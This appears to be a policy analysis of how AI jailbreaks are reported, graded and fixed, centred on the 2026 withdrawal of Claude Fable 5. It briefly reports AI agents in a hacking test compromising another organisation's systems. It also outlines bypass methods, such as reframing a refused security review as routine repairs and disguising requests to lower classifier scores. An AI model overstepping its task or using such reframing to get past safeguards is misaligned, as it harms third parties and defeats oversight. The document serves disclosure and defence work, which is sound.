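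The disagreement is partly about the definition of "jailbreak". In the usual sense, talking a model out of its refusal is a jailbreak, even if the other safeguards hold. Anthropic used a stricter definition, in which a jailbreak must also provide meaningful help with something dangerous. On the CJS scale, both sides could have said that Pliny had a jailbreak and that it was CJS-0 if Anthropic was right about the hacking answers.

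The scale wouldn't have established the facts. An outside expert could check whether the information in the screenshots was already public, but only Anthropic could check in its logs which model had written the answers. Its explanation is plausible, since Fable 5's service sends blocked requests to the older Opus 4.8, but the public could not verify it. The system prompt matters much less because Anthropic publishes its system prompts.

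Pliny made another claim in July 2026 but withheld the method. This keeps the technique away from criminals, but it also prevents other researchers from reproducing the result, so both the claim and any company denial are hard to check. A trusted third party could test the method in private and publish only the grade.

### Where a finder can report a jailbreak

What a researcher can do with a finding depends on the company and the type of danger. Barton-Cooper and Gleave compared the main routes in August 2026:

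| Company and type of jailbreak | Route | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, hacking (Fable 5) | Public programme on HackerOne | Open to anyone; unpaid; no non-disclosure agreement |
| Anthropic, weapons | Bug bounty | Accepted applicants only; non-disclosure agreement |
| OpenAI, weapons | Bug bounty | Accepted applicants only; non-disclosure agreement |
| Google | Feedback buttons and a legal form in its products | No guarantee of action |
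| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Email address | Outside the company's bounty programme |

Meta, Google and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their ordinary programmes for reporting security flaws. Those programmes cover problems such as access to another user's account.

In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Google's feedback buttons let users mark an answer as unsafe but not describe the technique behind it, which is what an engineer would most need to know.

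Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may make companies reluctant to acknowledge reports, since a written record could later help someone prove negligence. They cite legal scholars who make this argument, and they point out that in April 2026 OpenAI supported a bill to limit AI companies' liability, though it later withdrew its support. This is evidence that companies worry about liability, but it doesn't show why a company failed to acknowledge any particular report, since outsiders can't tell fear of lawsuits from an understaffed safety team.

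Anthropic's HackerOne programme is much more open than its weapons bounty. Researchers may publish their findings once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and they may report the same jailbreak to other companies. But they are not paid, and Anthropic has warned that without well-paid ways to report jailbreaks, some people may sell them on the black market.

Bug bounty rules can exclude important findings. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* criticises one programme for accepting only safety flaws that researchers can reproduce at least half the time. An attacker can keep repeating a jailbreak that works on one attempt in ten until it succeeds. The rule saves staff from investigating flukes, but a lower threshold with more test runs would do the same and reject fewer real weaknesses.

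### The dispute over secrecy

A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) can prevent a researcher from publishing a jailbreak before the provider has repaired it. The agreements for OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounties are broader. OpenAI's covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications. Anthropic's forbids participants from discussing even resolved jailbreaks outside the programme without the company's express consent.

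In ordinary software security, a researcher usually keeps a flaw private for a few months and then publishes it. The deadline gives the company time to act and a reason not to delay. A permanent NDA removes that reason. It can also leave a researcher unsure whether to warn a second company whose model has the same weakness.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that NDAs should permanently keep the full prompts and dangerous answers secret, but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a repair or a fixed period. Researchers could also tell governments and other affected companies. This seems a reasonable compromise, because attackers could use the prompts, while a general description lets the public see how often a company's safeguards fail and how long repairs take.

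Companies can already share some findings with each other. The Frontier Model Forum announced an information-sharing agreement in March 2025 (*Publications*). Barton-Cooper and Gleave want companies to publish how much they use the agreement, because outsiders can't otherwise tell whether a jailbreak found in one model leads to fixes in others.

### How a jailbreak differs from a software bug

In *From bugs to bypasses*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in September 2025, the institute and the National Cyber Security Centre examined how far software security practices could carry over to AI. Professional Security reports that the post recommended principles for bounty programmes for safeguard bypasses and for disclosure programmes, which give people a way to report them. The advice drew on the centre's existing guidance on software flaws and on AISI's experience of judging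 a Gray Swan jailbreaking contest. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, the two bodies thought the new bounties from OpenAI and Anthropic could help the way disclosure helps with ordinary software.

The comparison between jailbreaks and ordinary software bugs works well until the repair. A patch usually fixes a bug permanently, but a reworded jailbreak may still get past a retrained classifier. Publishing the details of an old jailbreak can therefore help an attacker even after the repair.

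One advantage of hosted models is that the provider can update safeguards for everyone at once. When a software company releases a patch, millions of customers have to install it, and publicity encourages them to do so. Users of a hosted model don't need the technical details of a jailbreak to protect themselves, so there is less reason to publish them, but also less reason to keep them secret for long.

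Google argues that disclosure programmes are poorly suited to jailbreaks because fixing them takes long-term work by people from several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks based on only a few examples. Both may be right, since a company can quickly block one class while the underlying weakness remains. Companies still have good reason to accept reports, because they can't block a class of jailbreaks until someone tells them what to look for.

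The same jailbreak may also work on several companies' models, whereas many software bugs affect one product. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, found that researchers often report a flaw to only one developer, or to nobody. They propose a standard report form and a coordination centre that would pass each report to every affected company. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has filled this role for software security since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI flaws into CERT's existing process, although companies can still choose not to engage.

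CNAS would give a similar job to CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA), which would reproduce each reported jailbreak, try variations, test it on other companies' models, grade it and decide what to make public. Government testers could see classified information about real attackers that an independent centre might lack. But the NSA also spies on foreign computer networks, so some researchers may fear that it would keep a useful jailbreak for itself. Either arrangement would create a store of working jailbreaks that criminals and foreign governments would want to steal.

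### Legal protection for researchers

A researcher who tests a model for jailbreaks without permission usually breaks the provider's usage policy, whatever their motives. The provider can close the account, and the researcher may worry about a lawsuit or prosecution. Many companies offer a "safe harbour", a promise not to take legal action against people who look for security flaws in good faith. Barton-Cooper and Gleave explain that this promise may not cover jailbreaks if the company has excluded them from its security programme.

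Longpre and Appel offer legal wording that companies could adopt to protect good-faith research on all kinds of AI flaws. HackerOne's *Response to UK Secure AI Infrastructure Call for Information* (2026) also asked the British government to support strong protections for researchers. HackerOne has a commercial interest because it makes its money from programmes for this kind of research, but independent academics have reached much the same conclusion.

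A company's promise of safe harbour can't bind prosecutors, other companies or the cloud service that hosts the model. It shouldn't protect someone who uses a jailbreak to attack a real network and calls it research afterwards. A workable safe harbour would cover testing that harms nobody, limit how much dangerous material a researcher may collect, and require a prompt private report.

### What providers must report by law

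Under the main AI laws in Europe and California, a provider generally doesn't have to report a jailbreak that has caused no harm.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. A jailbreak counts as a serious incident only if it has led to a result such as a death, serious damage to health or property, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI sets deadlines for these reports.

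The AI Office could still learn of a severe jailbreak through the reports that companies must give it if they sign the code's safety chapter. These reports explain why a company considers a model's risks acceptable, and the company must update them if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined that case. A universal jailbreak for biological weapons might well require an update, but a minor jailbreak would not. In August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's rules for these models.

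California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Under most of the law's definition, an incident counts only if it causes actual harm. No harm is required if a model deceives its developer to escape its controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, but a jailbreak wouldn't normally qualify because it is the user who gets around the controls. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a company could break the law by denying a dangerous jailbreak even if it had no duty to disclose it.

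New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have covered a critical failure of technical controls if the failure clearly showed an increased risk of critical harm. A universal jailbreak for weapons could have met that test before anyone was hurt. But Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on the understanding that amendments would bring it closer to California's law, and under California's definition the same jailbreak would not be reportable until it had caused harm.

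## What do providers change after a jailbreak is found?

After a jailbreak report, a provider's response can range from retraining a single filter to withdrawing the model from every customer, and most responses fall between these. Providers also make the same changes for other reasons, such as a more capable model or complaints about false positives, so a change that comes soon after a jailbreak may be unrelated to it.

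The table lists responses roughly from mildest to most severe. The last column gives any link the provider itself made between the jailbreak and the response.

| Response | Example | Did the provider link it to a jailbreak? |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining a classifier | Anthropic, Fable 5, July 2026 | Yes, to the technique that Amazon researchers reported |
| Widening the safety margin | OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | To adaptive attacks in general |
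| Offering a weaker model for blocked requests | OpenAI, GPT-5.6, July 2026 | Only indirectly, as relief from stricter filters |
| Keeping user data longer | Anthropic, Fable 5, June 2026 | To jailbreaks in general |
| Restricting risky accounts | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | To jailbreaks in general |
| Verifying identity | OpenAI, Trusted Access for Cyber, July 2026 | No, to the risk of malicious use |
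| Moving a capability into trusted access | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | No, to the model's hacking ability |
| Excluding countries or entities | OpenAI, July 2026 | No |
| Withdrawing a model | Anthropic, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Yes, but it acted on a US government order |

In these examples, only the mildest and most severe changes were linked to one particular jailbreak. This may partly reflect how long each change takes. A company can retrain a classifier within weeks, but a new identity check or data rule needs much more planning, so a single report is unlikely to explain it.

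### Repairing and tightening the filters

When someone reports a jailbreak, OpenAI reproduces it, changes the safeguards and then tests whether the jailbreak still works. If the change involves retraining a classifier, engineers need examples of the jailbreak. They also need harmless requests that look similar, or the classifier may learn to block those too. Timm and colleagues recommend turning each jailbreak into a reusable template, so that later tests cover variations as well as the original.

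OpenAI went through this cycle repeatedly before it released GPT-5.6. Four private firms began testing on June 3, 2026, and OpenAI says that by launch it had dealt with everything they found. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also reran the jailbreaks from earlier rounds, and it has a team on call day and night to respond to new ones.

Anthropic's repair of Fable 5 is the clearest case of a company retraining a classifier because of one jailbreak. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported that the model returned on July 1 with the new classifier in place.

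Widening the safety margin can be quicker, because the provider can keep the same classifier and lower the score at which it blocks. Suppose a classifier blocks anything that scores 0.8 or more, and a jailbreak disguises a harmful request so that its score drops from 0.95 to 0.7. Lowering the threshold to 0.6 stops the jailbreak, even if nobody knows why the disguise works. It also blocks every harmless request that scores between 0.6 and 0.8.

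According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of previous models. The company said it was being more conservative while it strengthened the system against adaptive attacks. It didn't name a particular jailbreak as the reason, but UK AISI had used such attacks to break the cyber safeguards in every round of testing.

The tenfold figure counts "potentially harmful" activity, which can include dual-use work by honest users as well as attacks, so it doesn't show that the safeguards stop ten times as many attackers. In OpenAI's offline tests, the reasoning monitor performed about as well as the one for GPT-5.5. Much of the increase probably comes from the new activation classifiers and from blocking a wider range of requests, rather than from identifying harmful requests more accurately.

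### Passing blocked requests to a weaker model

A stricter filter is less frustrating if users can still get an answer from another model. Anthropic automatically sent blocked Fable 5 requests to Opus 4.8 at launch and to Opus 5 by August (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). OpenAI lets users of ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex choose whether to retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model.

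Falling back to a weaker model makes a partly successful jailbreak less useful to an attacker. Even if the weaker model complies, its help may be no better than what other tools offer. But weaker models can still be dangerous, as Trajectory Labs' tests of Fable 5.1 showed, so the fallback model needs good safeguards too.

OpenAI introduced the retry option because its stricter filters hinder legitimate users. Anthropic had its fallback in place when Fable 5 launched, before Amazon's researchers reported their jailbreak.

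### Keeping user data for 30 days

With Fable 5, Anthropic began requiring customers to let it keep their data for 30 days. The company said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* that this lets it research and mitigate jailbreaks, and admitted that the change had hurt its relations with customers.

A jailbreak report may describe only one person's use of a technique. With a month of stored conversations, staff can look for other people who used it, see what they obtained, and collect examples for retraining the classifier. Anthropic ran this kind of check after Pliny's claim in June.

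If attackers have used a technique for ten weeks before someone reports it, more than half of the records of its use are already gone.

Anthropic linked the rule to jailbreaks in general, since it introduced the rule with the model. The terms may differ for later models. Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 'sets a new standard'* that Fable 5.1 came with new privacy safeguards.

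### Restricting and banning accounts

Developing a jailbreak usually takes many failed attempts, which can reveal the attacker. OpenAI looks for patterns such as repeated attempts to combine several exploits or requests for practical help that its biology rules forbid. It may also act against dual-use work it would normally allow if the user shows signs of malicious intent.

Restricting a single user is harder when that user reaches the model through another company's app. Suppose a tutoring business with 50,000 pupils builds its app on GPT-5.6, and one pupil keeps trying to jailbreak it. If all the requests appear to come from the business, OpenAI may have to choose between restricting everyone and restricting nobody. Businesses can therefore attach a "safety identifier" to each request, which lets OpenAI act against one end user without restricting the others.

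With Astra, OpenAI began applying stricter refusals to higher-risk users, a measure short of a ban. OpenAI says this is part of making Astra more resistant to jailbreaks. Its monitoring systems also consider more context than usual for those users, which makes it harder to hide an attack by spreading it over several conversations.

OpenAI calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool" because its automated systems will flag some people doing valuable defensive work. It has expanded trusted access partly to give those people another option.

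Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) similarly allows the company to warn users it suspects of breaking the rules, slow or limit their service, or suspend or end their access. The policy also covers people who use Claude through a cloud company or another firm's product, so attackers are subject to it even without an Anthropic account.

### Checking who users are

A ban has little effect if the banned person can open another account under a false name. Under a policy change that took effect on July 8, 2026, Anthropic may ask consumers to confirm their age or identity in certain circumstances, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Privacy Policy Adds Age and Identity Verification Language for Claude Users*.

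Anthropic published that change on June 8, the day before it launched Fable 5, so it can't have been a response to the jailbreak that Amazon's researchers reported later. The change also doesn't apply to business accounts or the developer platform. Someone who wanted to automate a search for jailbreaks would probably use the developer platform, so the new check may do little to stop the most systematic attackers.

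### OpenAI's trusted access programmes

OpenAI uses identity checks mainly to decide who can get more help than the default service gives. In its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, individuals can verify their identity and request access, and organisations can apply for whole teams. Members can get help with tasks such as analysing malware, confirming that a reported vulnerability is real, and checking that a patch works.

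Individual members must also turn on Advanced Account Security, or they lose access to the models with the strongest hacking abilities and go back to the default service. Without that protection, a thief could take over a vetted account and get all the extra help its owner had qualified for, with no need for a jailbreak.

Trusted Access for Biology Research, which grew out of an earlier programme called Life Science Special Access, is open only to organisations. OpenAI checks each institution, reviews how it plans to use the model and monitors its use. Members may get help with some sensitive laboratory work that the default service blocks. Neither programme removes monitoring or allows the highest-risk kinds of help.

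OpenAI has strengthened its cyber safeguards with each launch since February 2026, when it released the first model it treated as having "High" hacking capability. It gave GPT-5.6 the same rating in July. In September, Astra became the first model it rated "Critical", meaning that, with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In one OpenAI test, which used 20 recently disclosed flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, Astra also found and exploited two previously unknown flaws.

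OpenAI therefore limited access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities. A small group of alpha testers would get them first, followed by vetted defenders in Daybreak Blue. Some of OpenAI's best results for Astra, including a perfect score on a test of writing exploits for known flaws, come from the version with Daybreak Blue access, so they don't measure what an ordinary customer can get from the model without a jailbreak.

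OpenAI attributed the split to Astra's capabilities and didn't connect it to a jailbreak. It had also delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened safeguards. Part of that delay followed what OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident, in which AI agents taking a hacking test compromised another organisation's systems. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks afterwards. Jailbreaks were therefore only one of several problems OpenAI was trying to solve at the time.

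### Anthropic's restricted models

Anthropic began restricting its most capable models before it had released a version that the public could jailbreak. In April 2026, it announced that it wouldn't release Claude Mythos Preview because of concerns about the model's hacking abilities. According to Space Daily's *Claude Fable 5 is the first Mythos-class AI released to the public* (2026), the same family of models had helped find 271 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser, some of them up to 20 years old.

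Poireault (2026), in *New Anthropic Fable 5 Is a "Mythos-Class" LLM Available to All*, reported that two months later Project Glasswing's partners got Mythos 5 and everyone else got Fable 5. Anthropic expects to keep blocking Fable 5 from high-risk dual-use work, such as testing a network by breaking into it, until the company has better ways of limiting such work to "known good actors". Better identity checks could therefore lead Anthropic to loosen its filters for some users.

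By September, Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 to vetted individuals and organisations through several trusted access programmes. It also used the model's capabilities in Claude Security, a product available to all Claude Enterprise customers, which gives many more companies some benefit from the model without direct access to it. This may also create fewer opportunities for jailbreaks if customers can use the product only for a limited set of tasks.

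### Excluding countries and withdrawing models

A provider can exclude whole groups instead of vetting individual users, by refusing service in a country or to a particular organisation wherever it operates. In July 2026, OpenAI said it was taking further steps to restrict access for high-risk entities and in high-risk jurisdictions, but it didn't name them. It said this in its description of Trusted Access for Cyber and didn't link the steps to a jailbreak.

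The most severe response is to withdraw the model, which cuts off both attackers and legitimate customers. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 to comply with a US government order, which the company understood to be based on a jailbreak. It objected that a narrow potential jailbreak shouldn't be enough to recall a model available to hundreds of millions of people. The case therefore shows how the government responded to a jailbreak, but it is little evidence of when a provider would choose to withdraw a model itself.

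### When providers loosen their safeguards

Providers sometimes start with very strict safeguards and relax them later. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic sent almost all biology questions to a weaker model because it had found in testing that Fable 5 could give someone trying to make a biological weapon significant help that they couldn't find elsewhere. But this safeguard also affected ordinary questions about symptoms, and some users reported that their sessions had stopped in the middle of harmless tasks.

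In August 2026, Anthropic cut the number of biology requests it passed to the weaker model by about 85%, Constantin reported. It had spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's constitution to reduce false positives, not in response to a jailbreak. Fable 5 now answers many more questions about lab results, symptoms and basic biology, but still blocks dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology.

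If the number of requests stayed the same, about 150 of every 1,000 that used to go to the weaker model still do. But the 85% figure includes all redirected requests, so it can't show whether more of the dangerous ones now get through.

A month later, Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says It Blocked Misuse of Its AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic had stopped misuse that could have supported biological weapons, and that its latest models had stronger safeguards on dual-use biology. This apparent reversal is compatible with the earlier announcement if "stronger" means stronger than in Anthropic's older models. Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released that month, has the same biology safeguards as Fable 5.

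Anthropic lets all users of Fable 5.1 look for vulnerabilities in source code, which Fable 5's safety margin had often blocked. However, it also widened the safety margin because the new model was better at hacking. Fable 5.1's safeguards still wrongly block fewer harmless requests than Fable 5's did at launch, but they block requests more often than those of Opus 5.

According to Anthropic, the jailbreak behind the June withdrawal was essentially a request for Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. Users of Fable 5.1 can now make a very similar request without a jailbreak. When Anthropic announced the new rule, it compared it with the rule for Opus 5 but didn't connect it to the June report.

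Anthropic said it had found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak in Fable 5.1. That doesn't rule out jailbreaks one level lower on its draft severity scale.

### Changes to usage policies

A jailbreak rarely gives a provider much reason to rewrite its usage policy, because people who use one to get dangerous help are usually breaking the existing rules. For example, Anthropic cited rapid advances in what AI agents could do when it added guidance on agents and cybersecurity in its *Usage policy update* (2025).

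The next annual update took effect on November 12, 2026. In its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), Anthropic cites its models' new capabilities, customer feedback, and misuse it had seen over the past year. None of these reasons is a jailbreak, although some of the misuse may have involved one.

Most of the changes clarify existing rules. For example, state media outlets and commercial firms had used Claude to run networks of fake accounts and invented news sites. Anthropic already prohibited this, but the rules were spread across sections on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation, so it combined them into one section on deceptive campaigns. It also added controls for when Claude takes physical actions on its own.

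Anthropic relaxed some rules in the same update. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, reported that political campaigns no longer face a blanket ban on using Claude for personalised vote targeting. Anthropic also removed journalism from the list of high-risk uses.

Anthropic made another change less than a month after the new policy took effect. *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis*, dated December 8, bans people from using Claude to develop new or better ways to break widely used encryption. The stated reason is that advanced models are rapidly getting better at mathematics. Anthropic again didn't mention a jailbreak.

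New filters enforce the ban. Anthropic expects them to affect fewer than six in every 100,000 sessions on its Opus model, but they may block some legitimate research in number theory and the design of new encryption. They also apply to vetted customers in its Cyber Verification Program. For most hacking tasks, Anthropic considers who is asking, but it has decided that the banned work is too dangerous for any customer.

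### What Google and xAI did

Before FAR.AI published its July 2026 report, it gave leading AI companies an unredacted version so they could correct errors and improve their security. Timm and colleagues also privately shared full transcripts of jailbroken answers with the affected providers. Google and xAI (now SpaceXAI) therefore had much more information than the public about the failures in Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5.

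*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI's public summary, mentions no changes by either company in response. The companies may have made fixes without announcing them, since the secrecy that Barton-Cooper and Gleave criticise may apply to fixes as well as jailbreaks.

Comparing successive models gives some indirect evidence. Grok 4.5 no longer had the universal biology jailbreaks that FAR.AI's expert found in Grok 4.3. But that improvement came before FAR.AI published its findings, and the test can't show what xAI changed or why. Grok 4.7 High scored better on F5 Labs' security index, but that is a different test.

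Running FAR.AI's 500 expert-guided attacks on the newest Grok and Gemini models would show whether the same weaknesses remain. FAR.AI plans to update its leaderboard with each major release, so it may eventually answer this question. Even then, outsiders wouldn't know whether a company had acted because of the private disclosure unless the company said so.

In *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, FAR.AI says its disclosures led OpenAI and Google to make fixes that improved GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. One disclosure concerned a test of whether models would try to persuade people of harmful ideas when openly asked to, which doesn't require a jailbreak.

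Google's improvement on that test didn't last. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* reports that Gemini 3 Pro almost never refused such requests, while GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted the harmful persuasion less than 10% of the time. Even if Google repaired Gemini 3.1 Pro after FAR.AI's disclosure, its later models would need testing for the same jailbreaks.

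## Why did a jailbreak report take Claude Fable 5 offline?

Anthropic took Fable 5 offline on June 12, 2026, because the US government had barred foreign nationals from using it and the company couldn't tell which of its users were foreign. The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak. Both sides agree on these facts but disagree about how dangerous the jailbreak was and whether Anthropic had refused to fix it.

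### From launch to shutdown

Fable 5 went on sale on Tuesday, June 9. Agencies in the Commerce Department had tested the model and approved it for launch days earlier, according to people quoted in *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*, a Financial Times story carried by The Irish Times. By Friday, the department had ordered Anthropic to restrict the model.

In between, researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon has invested $13 billion in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. It told Anthropic about the finding first, and then Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, spoke to senior officials. Accounts differ on whether he first spoke to them on Thursday or Friday, and it is unclear who started the conversation. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites an unnamed source who told Politico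 that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

Officials then had several calls with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who argued that the bypass was narrow. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told him he was making a bad decision. At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department.

In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, anywhere in the world. Bloomberg saw a copy, and its story, republished by News Times as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), reports that Lutnick gave no reason for the restrictions and threatened criminal and civil penalties. A person close to the company said it had 90 minutes to comply.

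The ban covered anyone who was neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so a French engineer in Seattle on a temporary visa couldn't use Fable 5, but an American on holiday in Paris could. An internet address might help a provider guess where a user is, but it doesn't reveal their nationality, and a business account may serve hundreds of employees. Anthropic therefore switched off both models for everyone. Its own foreign employees would have lost access anyway, including any needed to work on a fix. Its older models stayed online.

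### What the Amazon researchers found

The most detailed public description of Amazon's paper comes from Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who created the first bug bounties at Microsoft and the Pentagon. Anthropic gave her a copy and asked for her opinion, which she published as Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. She believed she was the only outside expert who had read the paper.

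According to Moussouris, the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems, but it did much of the same work when the researchers presented the task as ordinary repairs. With more manual work, they turned its output into scripts that tested the patches.

Anthropic describes the results in slightly more worrying terms, saying that Fable 5 identified a number of vulnerabilities and produced code showing how to exploit one of them. The two descriptions may refer to the same thing, since one way to test a security patch is to run the attack it is supposed to stop.

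Anthropic then checked whether other models could do what Fable 5 had done. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. All eight models that Anthropic tested on the exploit, including its own small model Haiku 4.5, could reproduce it.

These comparisons are good evidence that the results in Amazon's paper gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence about what others could have done with the technique. Although Fable 5's underlying model is much better than Haiku 4.5 at hacking, an easy flaw can't reveal the difference. Someone could have tried the technique on important software with flaws that nobody had found yet. Anthropic says the technique exposed no unique Mythos-level capabilities, but its published comparisons cover only the flaws in Amazon's paper. A test on much harder code would have been more informative.

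### The government's case

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, gave the administration's account on X the day after the order. He said a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak, and officials had asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, but he had refused. According to Sacks, the administration then imposed the controls reluctantly. Other officials told Politico that they had spent hours asking Anthropic to work with them and that the controls were a last resort.

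Officials had good reason to take the warning seriously. Amazon stood to lose money if Anthropic's business suffered, so it had little obvious incentive to exaggerate. Jassy also seems to have raised concerns about the most advanced models in general, not just Anthropic's.

Anthropic's own warnings strengthened the government's case. The Hacker News reported that, shortly before the order, Anthropic's researchers had said Mythos-class models could turn newly disclosed flaws into working exploits within hours, and sometimes minutes. They estimated that one person with no specialist knowledge could process a month's patches in an afternoon for a few thousand dollars. An official who believed this could reasonably worry about any failure in the public version's safeguards, even if the first examples were trivial. Nobody yet knew how much the technique could get the model to do, and other people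 could look for the technique while the model stayed online.

This argument is also a possible answer to the complaint that the government left rival models alone. An administration official told Axios that no other model on the market exceeded Mythos's capability level, and that any future model that did would have to go through the government before release.

Officials may also have had a reason for the order that had little to do with Amazon. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cited a person familiar with the matter who said officials suspected that a group linked to China had accessed Mythos. If they were right, the danger was greater than any described in Amazon's paper, because Mythos had fewer safeguards and an intruder might not have needed a jailbreak. The suspicion could help explain why the order covered Mythos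 5, which Anthropic had never offered to the public.

However, the public evidence for this comes from one unnamed source, and Albergotti couldn't establish which group was involved, how it got access or how the White House knew. Anthropic said that officials hadn't raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak and the controls, and that it already prohibited use of its products from within China. Nolan later wrote that the group used the jailbreak Amazon found, but Albergotti didn't report that.

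### The case that this was ordinary defensive work

Moussouris argues that Amazon's researchers asked Fable 5 for the same help that defenders need. People who maintain software have to find flaws, fix them and check that the fixes work. She doesn't consider the finding a bypass because, in her view, Anthropic couldn't remove the model's ability to help with this work without making it worse at defence.

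Moussouris had seen export rules cause similar trouble. In 2013, the countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement on exports of weapons and dual-use technology, added controls on "intrusion software". The wording was so broad that it also covered people who reported vulnerabilities or responded to attacks. She served on the US expert group that spent years negotiating exemptions for them.

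Many in the industry agreed with her. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that more than a hundred executives, from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google, asked the administration to lift the ban. Signatories of an open letter described in CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat* argued that Mythos-class models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and pointed out that OpenAI's Daybreak, which offered similar help, was unaffected.

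According to Moussouris, the colleagues who signed the letter with her hadn't read Amazon's paper. Their experience is useful evidence of what other models could do and how much defenders valued these models, but it can't establish what Amazon found.

Anthropic also objected to the precedent in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on the evening of the order. The company argued that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases, since no provider can prevent such jailbreaks. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who runs a security research centre at Georgetown University, told the Financial Times that the government should expect similar results from OpenAI's and Google's models.

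The officials' capability threshold limits that objection, because a rule that applied only to models at Mythos's level would not have affected most releases in June 2026. But it would affect more of them as other companies caught up, and the government hadn't published the threshold.

Moussouris and the officials could both be right about the behaviour, because finding flaws in code can help both defenders and attackers. Amazon's technique got past a safeguard, though Anthropic says the jailbreak was minor and reached only work within the safety margin.

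Anthropic's defence also has a weakness. On June 30, it said that all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported so far were minor, but its system card had described on launch day a UK AISI jailbreak that produced help with offensive hacking. That seems more serious than what Amazon found, which apparently led to the order. Officials looking for evidence that the safeguards could fail already had a better example in a public document.

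### What remains disputed

The two sides' accounts of the final hours are hard to reconcile. Sacks says Amodei refused to fix the jailbreak. A person familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had not been told earlier of a national security threat, and Anthropic complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence. Officials may have spent hours discussing the jailbreak without calling it a national security threat or warning that an order would follow. There is no public record of the calls, so outsiders can't tell whether Amodei refused to fix the jailbreak or only disputed the need for a fix.

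Security experts told the Financial Times that fixing this kind of problem would take weeks of research. If so, the only immediate way to comply with a request to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model was to withdraw it.

The number of jailbreaks behind the decision is also uncertain. CNAS wrote that officials had heard about jailbreaks by researchers at Amazon and several other companies, but Anthropic understood that the government had heard about only one.

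It is also unclear how much testing the government did itself. S&P Global (2026) reported that at a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. When members of Congress asked whether his bureau had done that analysis, he said that was the job of another part of the department and named CAISI.

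But Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI already thought so on June 12, its view gave little support for an emergency order. CAISI may have reached that view only later, or officials may have decided that even strong safeguards weren't enough for a model this capable. This account of CAISI's opinion also comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in presenting it favourably.

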